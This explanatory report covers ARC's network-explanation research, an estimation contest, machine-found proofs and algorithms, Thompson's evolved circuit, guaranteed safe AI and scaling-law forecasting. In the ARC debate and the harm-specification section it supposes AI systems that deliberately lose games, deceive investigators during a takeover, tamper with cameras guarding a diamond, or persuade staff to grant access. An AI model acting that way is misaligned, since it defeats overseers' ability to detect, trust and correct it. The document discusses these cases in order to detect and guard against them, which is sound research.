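The main use would be for rare disasters. Suppose a program labels a model's output catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^(−18). Finding one with random inputs would take about 10^18 runs, or nearly 3 million years at a billion runs a day. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each probability from about a million runs, or 3 million in all, and multiply the results. These estimates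 would be rough, since each condition would occur only about once, but 100 million runs per condition would bring each estimate to within about 10%.

Estimating the probability from so few runs works only if the three conditions are independent. If they actually occurred together once in a billion runs, the estimate would be a billion times too low, and 3 million runs would almost certainly not reveal the error. The evidence for independence therefore has to come from the structure of the model.

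In full, the principle says that for every network design there is an estimator, and for every setting of the weights there is an explanation π about as long as the weights or shorter. Given π and a tolerance ε, the estimator has to meet three requirements:

- It takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its average squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what 1/ε² random runs would achieve.
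- It is mechanistic.

An explanation π could simply contain the answer without explaining it. ARC prevents this by having the estimator answer randomly chosen questions, so the same π has to be useful for many questions.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but ARC gives examples. In one, a circuit computes "(x and y) and (y and z)" from random bits. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so a naive estimate is that the whole expression is true 1/16 of the time. The correct figure is 1/8 because y appears in both brackets, and a good explanation would include this fact. In another example, an estimator has no explanation beyond an argument that the average output should be 0. It tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator has to count those 100 inputs as 1 and all the others as 0, because it has found no reason why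 the others should behave the same way. The explanation therefore has to supply everything a sampler gets from assuming its sample is typical.

The principle allows for luck. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits uses only the first ten and happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The only explanation needed is that the other 90 bits don't matter. The estimator can then try all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer, while a sampler would need about 10,000 runs to tell 49% from 50%.

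The principle described so far is only that an explanation exists. A stronger version, "train and explain", adds that a second program running alongside training can find it in about the same amount of time. This would roughly double the computation needed for training. The explanations are meant to let a program calculate things such as the probability of a catastrophe. ARC doesn't expect people to understand them, and they may be as long and as obscure as the network.

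### Passing a distribution through a network

ARC started with random weights, which every network has before training. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimated the average output of such networks without running them on a single input. Their method follows the whole distribution of inputs through the layers:

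1. The inputs are independent numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. The weighted total in each first-layer unit also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and a variance equal to the sum of the squared weights.
3. The unit then applies ReLU. If the total has mean 0 and variance 1, the result has a mean of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and a variance of about 0.34.
4. The next layer's weights turn these means, variances and covariances into those of its own totals. The method treats the new totals as bell curves and goes back to step 3.

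The bell curve in step 4 is a good approximation in a wide network, because each total is the sum of many small and nearly independent contributions. More accurate versions of the method also track some of the distribution's departures from a bell curve, using statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulant is the mean, the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and those of third and higher order are zero for a bell curve. If the method tracks cumulants up to order K in a network of width n, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K. Each further order takes about n times as much computation.

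Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed depth and a high enough accuracy, the best version needs time proportional to n/ε², while sampling needs n²/ε². The proof assumes that each unit applies a polynomial, but their experiments used ReLU. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling.

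Depth is a problem because each layer adds another approximation. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error grows like (L/n)^K for L hidden layers, so doubling the depth would multiply the error by eight when K = 3. Sampling error does not grow with depth.

The method did best on rare events. In one test, it estimated how often the total in a final unit exceeds 3. It used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs of the network, and its relative error was under 30% even for probabilities near one in 570,000. Sampling with that many runs would nearly always find no cases of an event that rare.

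These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised the code. It also has no guarantee for trained networks, where particular high-order departures from the bell curve can become important. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as part of the base case. The inductive step would update the explanation after each step of gradient descent, which ARC expects to be much harder.

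### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, which hosts programming contests, opened a competition to find better methods. Each entry was a program that received the weights of a random ReLU network and estimated the average output of every unit in the last layer. In the two main phases, an entry could use about as much arithmetic as it takes to run the network on 65,000 inputs. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* strongly predicted that the best possible algorithms would not use sampling.

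AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. The Phase 1 networks were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep.

*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) is a contestant's unofficial, AI-assisted digest of other entrants' reports. According to the digest, many of the strongest entries spread their inputs evenly over all directions instead of picking them at random. In one team's test, random inputs gave 2.36 times as much error as an evenly spread set. The same team also built an estimator that uses no sampling. Its error at the last layer was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order method, but still 7.94 times that of evenly spread sampling.

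In these deep networks, mechanistic reasoning from the weights was more useful as an aid to sampling than as a replacement for it. The team used a mechanistic estimate of the ninth layer to correct its samples, which reduced the final error by 17.6%. Other contestants reduced the amount of arithmetic by finding and skipping units that were almost always at zero.

For Phase 2 the organisers made the networks 1,024 units wide and only 16 layers deep, so that methods like ARC's would be more competitive. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. The final ranking depends on a re-run on new networks, and a contestant on AIcrowd's forum said the winners would be announced on 15 November. At least one Phase 2 entry still used sampling. In August, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) reported a weighted average of a mechanistic estimate (75%) and a sampling estimate (25%), a combination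 that helps when the two methods make different errors. Its error score on a public set of 100 networks was about 25% lower than that of its baseline.

A purely mechanistic winner in Phase 2 would not overturn the result for the deeper networks of Phase 1. But if the conjectured error formula is right, depth matters only relative to width. The ratio of depth to width was 1/8 in Phase 1, 1/64 in Phase 2, and about 1/128 in GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 96 layers of width 12,288. Depth may therefore be less of an obstacle in large models than Phase 1 suggests, but their weights are not random, which is a larger obstacle.

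### Christiano's two bets

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and returned to lead it in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that ARC's plan rests mainly on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is "very likely". The second is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, which he gives "less than 50-50" odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

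He supports the first bet with the record of mathematics and physics. Simulated billiard balls may end up on one side of the table more often than expected, or a search algorithm may succeed 99% of the time when the expected rate was 1%. In essentially every case, he argues, people eventually found an analysis that roughly agreed with the results. He sees neural networks as more complex than these systems but not different in kind. The record is probably biased, though, because researchers tend to choose problems they can make progress on and drop the others. Some of the undecided six-state Turing machines are vastly smaller than a language model, yet they behave chaotically for reasons nobody has found.

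Mathematicians found thousands of phenomena by hand and explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated ones, and the second bet is that it can also find their explanations. For this to work, researchers need a score that measures whether an explanation is improving, much as the loss does for a network. The results on random networks provide little evidence for this bet, because no search selected their weights and they had no learned structure to find.

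Christiano uses a chess program to illustrate a successful explanation. The explanation would let another program calculate how often the chess program wins from a given position, with less computation than playing the games out. If the chess program played badly on purpose in certain games, its calculated chance of winning would drop in those games, though the calculation would not show that it was losing on purpose. Similarly, developers could estimate the probability that an investigation of an incident would find something badly wrong. Christiano expects this probability to rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, but he concedes that this method fails if the takeover would also deceive the investigators.

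Christiano writes that explaining the AlgZoo networks to ARC's standard would be a huge milestone. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of it. He puts the chance that the full plan will work at about 0%. Christiano replied to him in 2026, after returning to ARC.

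Matolcsi doubts the no-coincidence principle even within mathematics. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect such a table to exist for every size divisible by four, but Matolcsi and his colleagues could not find a simple reason why. ARC therefore has to believe either that the mathematicians are wrong or that there is a simple reason nobody has found. Matolcsi calls this an awkward belief to base an AI safety plan on.

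Matolcsi worries most about facts that a network picked up from its data. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing inside the network explains why a man of that name became president. An explanation has to accept some facts like this without further reasons. But if it can also accept "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" in the same way, it is useless for safety. Matolcsi could not see how to decide which facts an explanation may accept.

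Christiano answers that ARC has changed its view. It once considered accepting facts such as "a queen is worth nine pawns" without explanation, but it now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system such as chess. Only facts about outside data need no explanation, and the search for explanations should prefer simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the search should not adopt it while a simpler account is available. This answer is sensible if ARC can find a measure of simplicity that ranks such facts correctly, which it has not yet tested. Christiano thinks it could do so quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

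Matolcsi also asks how the search would divide its effort. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not connected the two. A search that gets credit for deeper explanations might use up its budget rediscovering gravity and never reach the part of the model that deceives people. Christiano replies that ARC no longer needs to divide effort among parts of the model's behaviour. It now seeks a single explanation, roughly as large as the model, that covers everything the model has learned. The estimator works out unstructured details when it has more computing time. He grants that a similar problem remains in choosing which facts about the data to learn. He proposes learning whatever is needed to predict the model's loss, which should include at least everything the model could have learned.

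Explanation is also difficult when a model deals with people or other AI systems. We normally explain why a shop has food by saying that its staff are competent and want to fill the shelves, without knowing how they do it. An explanation of an AI system that guards a diamond may need similar steps. But "the system is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" is equally true of a system that protects the diamond and one that tampers with the cameras. If the system builds another AI to do the job, the same ambiguity applies to the new one. Christiano agrees that ARC's methods cannot guarantee that the second AI is safe. ARC would offer AI systems doing such research the same techniques it offers human researchers.

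The explanation also has to be built up alongside the network from the start of training, so a developer who keeps adapting an old model might have to train a new one from scratch. As Matolcsi understood it, ARC itself thought this practical obstacle might be fatal to its plans.

Christiano accepts that his answers make the plan more ambitious, because they move most of the difficulty to explaining networks in purely computational settings. In those settings, ARC could not excuse a failure by calling the unexplained part a fact about the data. Matolcsi says he would be "extremely impressed and surprised" by one method that explained several small networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, and that such a result would change his mind to some extent.

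## Can the result of a search be checked without being understood?

ARC looks for explanations of networks because nobody has a quick way to confirm that a large network behaves well on every input. Many other results of search are easy to confirm. If a program that nobody understands returns two factors of a 200-digit number, anyone can check them by multiplying. How useful such a check is depends on whether it covers everything people want from the result.

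### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

One such result is a method for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices. Each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products, so the usual method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 matrix of blocks, so using his method on the blocks and again inside them takes 7 × 7 = 49. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a method for complex matrices that takes 48. (Some older methods take fewer, but they assume that ab = ba, which is false when a and b are blocks, so nobody can use them on larger matrices in this way.)

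In AlphaEvolve, a language model writes variations on existing programs, a fixed evaluator scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. Here the programs themselves searched for multiplication methods.

Strassen's method shows how these methods work. The top right entry of a 2-by-2 answer should be a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Strassen computes it as

a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂.

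Multiplying out the brackets gives a₁₁b₂₂ once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign. These terms cancel, leaving the two wanted products. The saving comes from reusing each multiplication in another entry of the answer.

AlphaEvolve's method has 48 such multiplications. Each one multiplies a weighted sum of the first matrix's 16 entries by a weighted sum of the second's, and each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of the 48 results. The whole method is therefore a list of 48 × (16 + 16 + 16) = 2,304 weights. It is correct if, for every choice of i, j and k from 1 to 16,

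Σ u(r,i) · v(r,j) · w(r,k) = t(i,j,k),

where the sum runs over the 48 multiplications r. The weights u and v belong to the entries of the two matrices, and w is the weight of multiplication r in entry k of the answer. The right-hand side is 1 if the product of entries i and j belongs in entry k, and 0 if it doesn't.

There are 16³ = 4,096 of these equations. In 64 of them, a wanted product has to appear exactly once, and in the other 4,032, an unwanted product has to cancel. Checking them all takes about 400,000 multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second. If the weights are exact fractions and every equation holds, the method is correct for every pair of complex matrices, so nobody has to know why the weights work or trust AlphaEvolve or its language model.

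The equations don't cover how many additions the method takes or how rounding errors build up. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) later removed the need for complex numbers. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gives a version with smaller rounding errors that takes 284 other operations, mostly additions. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduced that number to 204. If additions and multiplications count equally, this version uses fewer operations than a well-known variant of Strassen's method with 15 additions only for matrices with more than about a million rows. Because the search minimized multiplications, the method it found is not necessarily the fastest.

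The check also can't show that 48 is the minimum. A method with 47 multiplications would be just as easy to confirm, but proving that none exists means ruling out every choice of weights.

### A program that mathematicians had to decipher

A finite list of equations settled the matrix problem for all inputs. In another case, AlphaEvolve produced a program whose output anyone could check one size at a time, but mathematicians wanted to know whether it worked for every size.

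Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, studied orderings of the numbers 0 to n − 1. One ordering lies above another if you can reach it from the lower one by swapping pairs of numbers, with each swap increasing how many pairs are out of order. The orderings between two chosen ones sometimes form a hypercube of dimension d, meaning that they correspond to the strings of d binary digits and moving up turns 0s into 1s. The researchers wanted to know how large d can be. They scored each program by a related number that is quick to compute and equals d for a hypercube. They had reached a score of 2n − 4 for even n and 2n − 5 for odd n by hand.

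They first used FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, to evolve a program for n = 11 alone. It scored 17 there, matching the construction by hand, but only 13 at n = 13, where 21 was possible. With AlphaEvolve, they averaged the scores for every n from 10 to 50 to favour programs with a general method. An overnight run, which would have cost about $70 at public prices, produced a program that scored 80 at n = 32, where the best construction by hand gives 60.

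Most of the program did nothing useful. It had an elaborate optimisation routine that almost never ran, and a search through many constructions that always ended with the same one. Williamson, one of the five mathematicians, writes in *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) that it took several days to work out what the useful part did. When n is a power of two, 2^m, the ordering comes from writing each position as m binary digits and reversing them. For n = 8, position 1 is 001, which becomes 100, or 4. The full ordering is 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7, and the other end of the hypercube is the same list backwards.

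Ellenberg and colleagues used this description to prove that the orderings in between form a hypercube of dimension m × 2^(m−1) for every m. No hypercube can have more than twice that dimension, because there are too few orderings to fill it. The program's scores up to n = 50 could not have established the result for every m. An adding machine that is right up to 62 can fail at 63, and the FunSearch program had already failed two steps beyond its training case.

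Ellenberg and colleagues suspect it is no coincidence that the program was readable, beat earlier constructions by a wide margin and worked for every power of two. That is plausible, since a regular pattern would explain all three, but it is one case. They contrast the program with a set of 512 points that FunSearch found in an eight-dimensional grid with three positions along each side. No three of the points are in a line, and the set was larger than any such set known before. A computer can confirm that no three are in a line by checking, for each of the 130,816 pairs of points, that the third point on their line is not in the set. Nobody has a satisfying explanation of why the set is so large, and Ellenberg and colleagues allow that there may not be one.

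### Proofs that nobody has read

A search can also look for the proof itself. In 2026 AI systems wrote many long proofs in Lean, a proof assistant like Coq. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as about 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note. Reading the Lean code at one line a second, without stopping, would take more than six months.

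If Lean accepts a proof, the stated theorem follows from the axioms, even if an unreliable AI system wrote the proof. People still have to read the statement and the definitions it uses, because either may not mean what they intended. For example, Lean's subtraction on natural numbers gives 0 when the true answer would be negative, so 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5. A theorem can also be true only because nothing satisfies its conditions. "Every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square" has a valid proof because there are no such primes. Similarly, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification "the output is in ascending order", so a specification for sorting also has to require that the output contains the same items as the input.

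Experts met this problem with OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object in four dimensions. A committee of five physicists and mathematicians reviewed the proof. In the committee's statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write that a computer settles whether the proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the construction passed. The committee also spent weeks comparing the definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work, which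 a proof checker would not detect.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a similar dispute over OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with an added force. Lean had accepted about 230,000 lines, but mathematicians disagreed about whether the formal statement captured the informal one.

Long projects add another risk, because AI agents write thousands of intermediate statements that can drift from what people meant. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE*, built a system of AI agents that work from a shared plan under human supervision, partly to prevent this drift. In 63 days the agents wrote 126,367 lines of Lean. The theorem they formalized supports a result about checking without understanding: a verifier with little computing power can confirm that a program halts by questioning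 two all-powerful but untrusted machines that share quantum entanglement. The formal version corrected some conditions and error bounds in the published proof that human experts had accepted.

Williamson writes that mathematicians have for centuries used proof as a stand-in for understanding, because understanding is hard to assess. Proof began to be a less reliable sign of understanding in the 1970s with the four-colour theorem, whose proof relied on a computer to check a great many cases. A more recent proof about Pythagorean triples takes up 200 terabytes. Williamson expects more proofs without understanding as AI improves. This is a loss for mathematicians, but not for someone who only needs the theorem to be true.

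### Proofs about real software

Software developers often have to check code without understanding it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs are 180 million lines long, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

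EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the theorems cover 239 entry points to the libraries. They prove only that, for inputs under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally without a crash or a memory error. A library that unpacks compressed files could meet this requirement and still return the wrong file every time. The guarantee is still useful because attackers often exploit memory errors.

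Google DeepMind proved more ambitious properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means that somebody who steals a user's current keys cannot read earlier messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of proof that rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for how the processor behaves. People have to trust those 26,000 lines, but Lean can check the proof, which is about 250 times as long. Still, 26,000 lines is a lot to read carefully, and far more than the 121 lines that state the busy beaver theorem.

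Both projects assume a mathematical model of the processor. This assumption is fairly safe for ordinary software, because chip makers work hard to make their products behave like the model. But a search that works directly on hardware is not limited to results that fit the model.

### Thompson's evolved circuit

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, ran an evolutionary search on a real chip whose cells can be rewired by software (*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*). Each cell normally acts as a simple logic gate and connects to its four neighbours. He used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which could be configured with 1,800 bits.

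The circuit had to tell two tones apart. Its input was an electrical signal that switched on and off either 1,000 or 10,000 times a second, and its output was supposed to be a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson gave the circuit no clock and no components outside the chip, and many people thought the task could not be done that way. A cell on the chip reacts within a few nanoseconds, while the slower tone takes a million nanoseconds to repeat.

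The search went as follows:

1. Thompson's software generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loaded each string onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones in random order, and scored the circuit by how much its average output differed between them.
3. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and filled the other 49 places by recombining and mutating strings, with better ones more likely to become parents.
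4. It returned to step 2.

The best of the first 50 circuits put out 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input. By generation 1,400, the output waveforms looked very strange, and Thompson wrote that those of generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd" to a digital designer. The circuit looked perfect at generation 3,500, and the last rare glitches disappeared at around generation 4,100. He stopped at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks.

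Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. Tracing the wires back from the output ruled out about half of them. He also held the outputs of as many cells constant as he could without harming the circuit, which left 32 that it needed. Some of these had no wired path to the circuit's output. Fixing one of them severely damaged performance, although its own output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields, but did not establish which.

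The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly across the roughly 10°C range of laboratory temperatures during the search. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows on a cool evening, the output for one of the tones started to flicker.

In this paper, Thompson tested the circuits in a different corner of the same chip, where the best one's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The paper did not test other chips, though people often retell the story as if the circuit failed on all of them. Thompson did expect trouble on other chips, since no two are exactly alike.

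The circuit met the requirement that Thompson had scored. He had not scored it on other chips or at other temperatures, so the search did not select for circuits that worked under those conditions. He proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. This would make the requirement more complete, but only for conditions that somebody thought to include.

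A proof based on the usual model of the chip would not have helped. In that model, a cell with no path to the output cannot affect the output, so an engineer could have proved that removing the cell was harmless. The circuit would still have stopped working once the cell was removed.

### Wireless chips that look random

Engineers have since used AI to design chips that are just as hard to understand but much easier to check. In 2024, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University and colleagues in India published a method for designing the metal structures that carry and filter signals in wireless chips. The software divides the area into small squares, each either metal or empty, and searches for a pattern that handles each frequency as required. A neural network predicts how a pattern will behave, so the search can try very many patterns quickly. The resulting designs look like random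 blotches, and a human designer could not easily say what any part is for.

These patterns also rely on electromagnetic coupling between pieces of metal that do not touch, but the equations for this coupling are well known and engineers' simulators include it. An engineer can therefore run a full simulation of a finished design without using the neural network that helped find it, then build the chip and measure it at the frequencies that matter. The requirement is also easier to state completely than Thompson's, because a metal pattern responds to signals in a regular way and has no memory of earlier inputs. However, measurements of one chip do not show how manufacturing faults or years of wear will affect the design.

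The designs are about as unreadable as Thompson's circuit, but they are easier to trust because the physical model covers the effects they exploit.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

When an advanced AI system writes a proof or a multiplication method, people can check the result without understanding how the system works. Its actions in the world are harder to check, as with Thompson's circuit, because developers can score them only under the conditions they think of and have no complete list of what they want. A more capable system will also find more ways to score well that nobody foresaw.

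In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed guaranteed safe AI, an approach to proving claims about such actions. It has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

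A water tank shows how this could work. The tank is 10 metres deep, and a neural network controls its pump.

- World model: each minute the pump raises the water by between 0 and 2 metres, as the network chooses, and customers lower it by between 0 and 1 metre.
- Specification: the water never rises above 10 metres.
- Proof: let a simple device switch the pump off whenever the level is above 8 metres. From 8 metres or below, the water can reach 10 metres at most in the next minute. From above 8 metres it can't rise at all. So if it starts at 10 metres or below, it stays there for ever.

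The proof holds whatever the network does, so nobody has to understand the network or run a verifier on it. This makes the approach attractive for systems that are too large to explain. One weakness is that a pump that never runs also meets the specification, even though it leaves the customers without water. Another is that the world model can be wrong. If a burst pipe nearby lets in half a metre a minute, the tank can overflow with the pump switched off, even though the proof is still valid.

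### What the British programme has delivered

The largest public test of the idea is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under Dalrymple and runs until the end of 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

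The plan changed in November 2025. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that Dalrymple cancelled an £18 million project to train specialised AI for the purpose, because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The money went to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, writes in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. She now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

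By December 2026 the programme had produced mainly theory and unfinished tools. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists many theoretical projects, some of them complete, on topics such as how to represent uncertainty and how to certify neural controllers. Ammann's reading list includes an April 2026 paper by two of the funded researchers on combining proofs about the parts of a system into a proof about the whole. Proofs about the parts are not enough, since two harmless programs can do harm together. Other teams are studying applications such as the supply of medicines. For cybersecurity, ARIA offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that builds verified software, which other experts will attack. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA had not yet announced the first successful teams.

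AI companies' general models have become good at proofs, as Dalrymple expected. The revised programme aims for results like the work on Signal and the 123 libraries. The more ambitious part of the original idea, a guarantee about what an advanced AI system does in the physical world, remains largely untested.

### Can anyone specify harm?

Critics of the proposal argue that this part cannot work, because nobody can write down all the ways to harm people or model the world well enough to predict them. Guaranteeing that an AI system never recommends a dangerous drug, for example, would require a world model that covers how the drug acts in every patient's body, along with whatever else the patient takes. Guaranteeing that a chatbot never talks anyone into a crime would require a model of human psychology that nobody has. The proposal's supporters know about this difficulty. Yampolskiy quotes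 a warning about it from Sanjit Seshia, who is one of Dalrymple's co-authors.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. If a proof limits the probability of disaster to ε when the world model is right, and the model has a probability μ of being wrong in some way that matters, then the overall probability of disaster is at most about

ε + μ.

If ε is one in a billion and μ is one in a hundred, the guaranteed bound is about one in a hundred, and a better proof would hardly improve it. μ may also be larger than it looks for an AI system that searches hard for effective actions, because such a search can come to rely on effects that the model leaves out, as Thompson's did.

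Supporters have partial answers. A world model need not be exact. The tank's model allows any demand between 0 and 1 metre a minute, so it doesn't have to forecast what customers will do. A wider range makes the model more likely to be right but proofs harder to find. If engineers allowed for the burst pipe, no rule for the pump could keep the tank from overflowing, and they would learn from the failed proof that the tank needs a drain. Ammann also proposes monitoring the running system and switching to a simpler backup when its behaviour departs from the model. This works for a tank that fills over several minutes, but not for harm that is already irreversible when the monitor detects it.

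Ammann accepts that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, and she wants better tools for people to examine them. Her plan also relies on AI systems to help write them. A proof checker can catch an AI system's bad proofs, but it can't catch a subtly wrong specification, which people might also miss. Her open questions include how far such systems will remain reliable.

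The best reply is that narrower guarantees are worth having even if the general one is unattainable. In a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, engineers put verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel into real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and the components withstood sustained attacks by experts. Dalrymple has suggested a verified firewall for power grids and water systems as a next step. In these cases the specification is fairly short, and the processor is built to match its model.

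Such guarantees would also protect against some of what a dangerous AI system might do. A system trying to break into a power station could not use a flaw that the proof had ruled out, though it could still try to persuade an employee to let it in.

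## How far can the behaviour of large language models be forecast?

Nobody has fully explained a large language model or specified everything it should do, so developers forecast its behaviour from measurements. How well this works depends mostly on what they are forecasting. They can predict a model's average error before they train it, but a small training experiment in 2025 had effects that surprised most of the experts asked about it.

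### Average loss

At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls steadily as the number of parameters N grows, roughly as

L(N) ∝ N^(−α),

with α about 0.076. Each tenfold increase in size thus lowers the loss by about 16%, provided there is enough training data.

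In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a formula that also includes the number of training tokens, D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. Hoffmann's team estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Increasing both tenfold takes about a hundred times as much computation and lowers the predicted loss to 1.81. The typical (geometric mean) probability the model assigns to the right token rises from about 14% to 16%.

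OpenAI reported in 2023 that such a formula had accurately forecast the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. These formulas become less reliable the further they are extrapolated. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted Hoffmann's data in 2024 and put E at 1.82. The losses predicted by the original and refitted formulas differ by about 0.04 for the 70-billion-parameter model, 0.07 for the model ten times larger, and 0.13 in the limit.

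### Benchmark scores and the dispute over emergence

A loss of 1.81 doesn't show whether a model can write a working program. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google listed many "emergent" abilities, which small models lacked and larger ones had. On some arithmetic problems, for example, scores stayed near zero as models grew and then rose sharply. If abilities appear like this, nobody can forecast them by extrapolating from the scores of small models.

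Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how people scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all of them are right. A model that gets each token right half the time scores 0.1%. At 90% per token it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%. A score that gave credit for each token would show that the model had improved gradually.

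The reply explains many of the jumps, but people who need the whole answer to be right still see one. To forecast it, they have to find a quantity that changes smoothly and work out how it translates into the score they care about. Meta did this for Llama 3 in 2024, first forecasting the probability that the model would give to correct answers on a set of school science questions, then converting this into a score. The forecast extended over four orders of magnitude of computation and was only slightly too low.

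In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie and colleagues re-examined published results and found that performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases.

Forecasting has also spread to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model generates answers, a grader scores them, and the software makes high-scoring answers more likely. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues showed in 2025 that scores during this stage tend to follow an S-shaped curve. They fitted the curve to the earlier part of a run that took 100,000 hours of processor time, and it predicted the rest well. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* forecasts the model's weights rather than its scores. Across 13 models and 10 training algorithms, the part of the weight change that matters most for reasoning grew in nearly a straight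 line. Developers can therefore stop training early and extrapolate the weights. This made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance.

### Success on a single task

A benchmark score is an average, so users can't predict from it whether a model will get their next question right. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of one large collection of questions correctly. Someone who knew only that figure would have to give o1 the same 84% chance of answering each question in the collection correctly.

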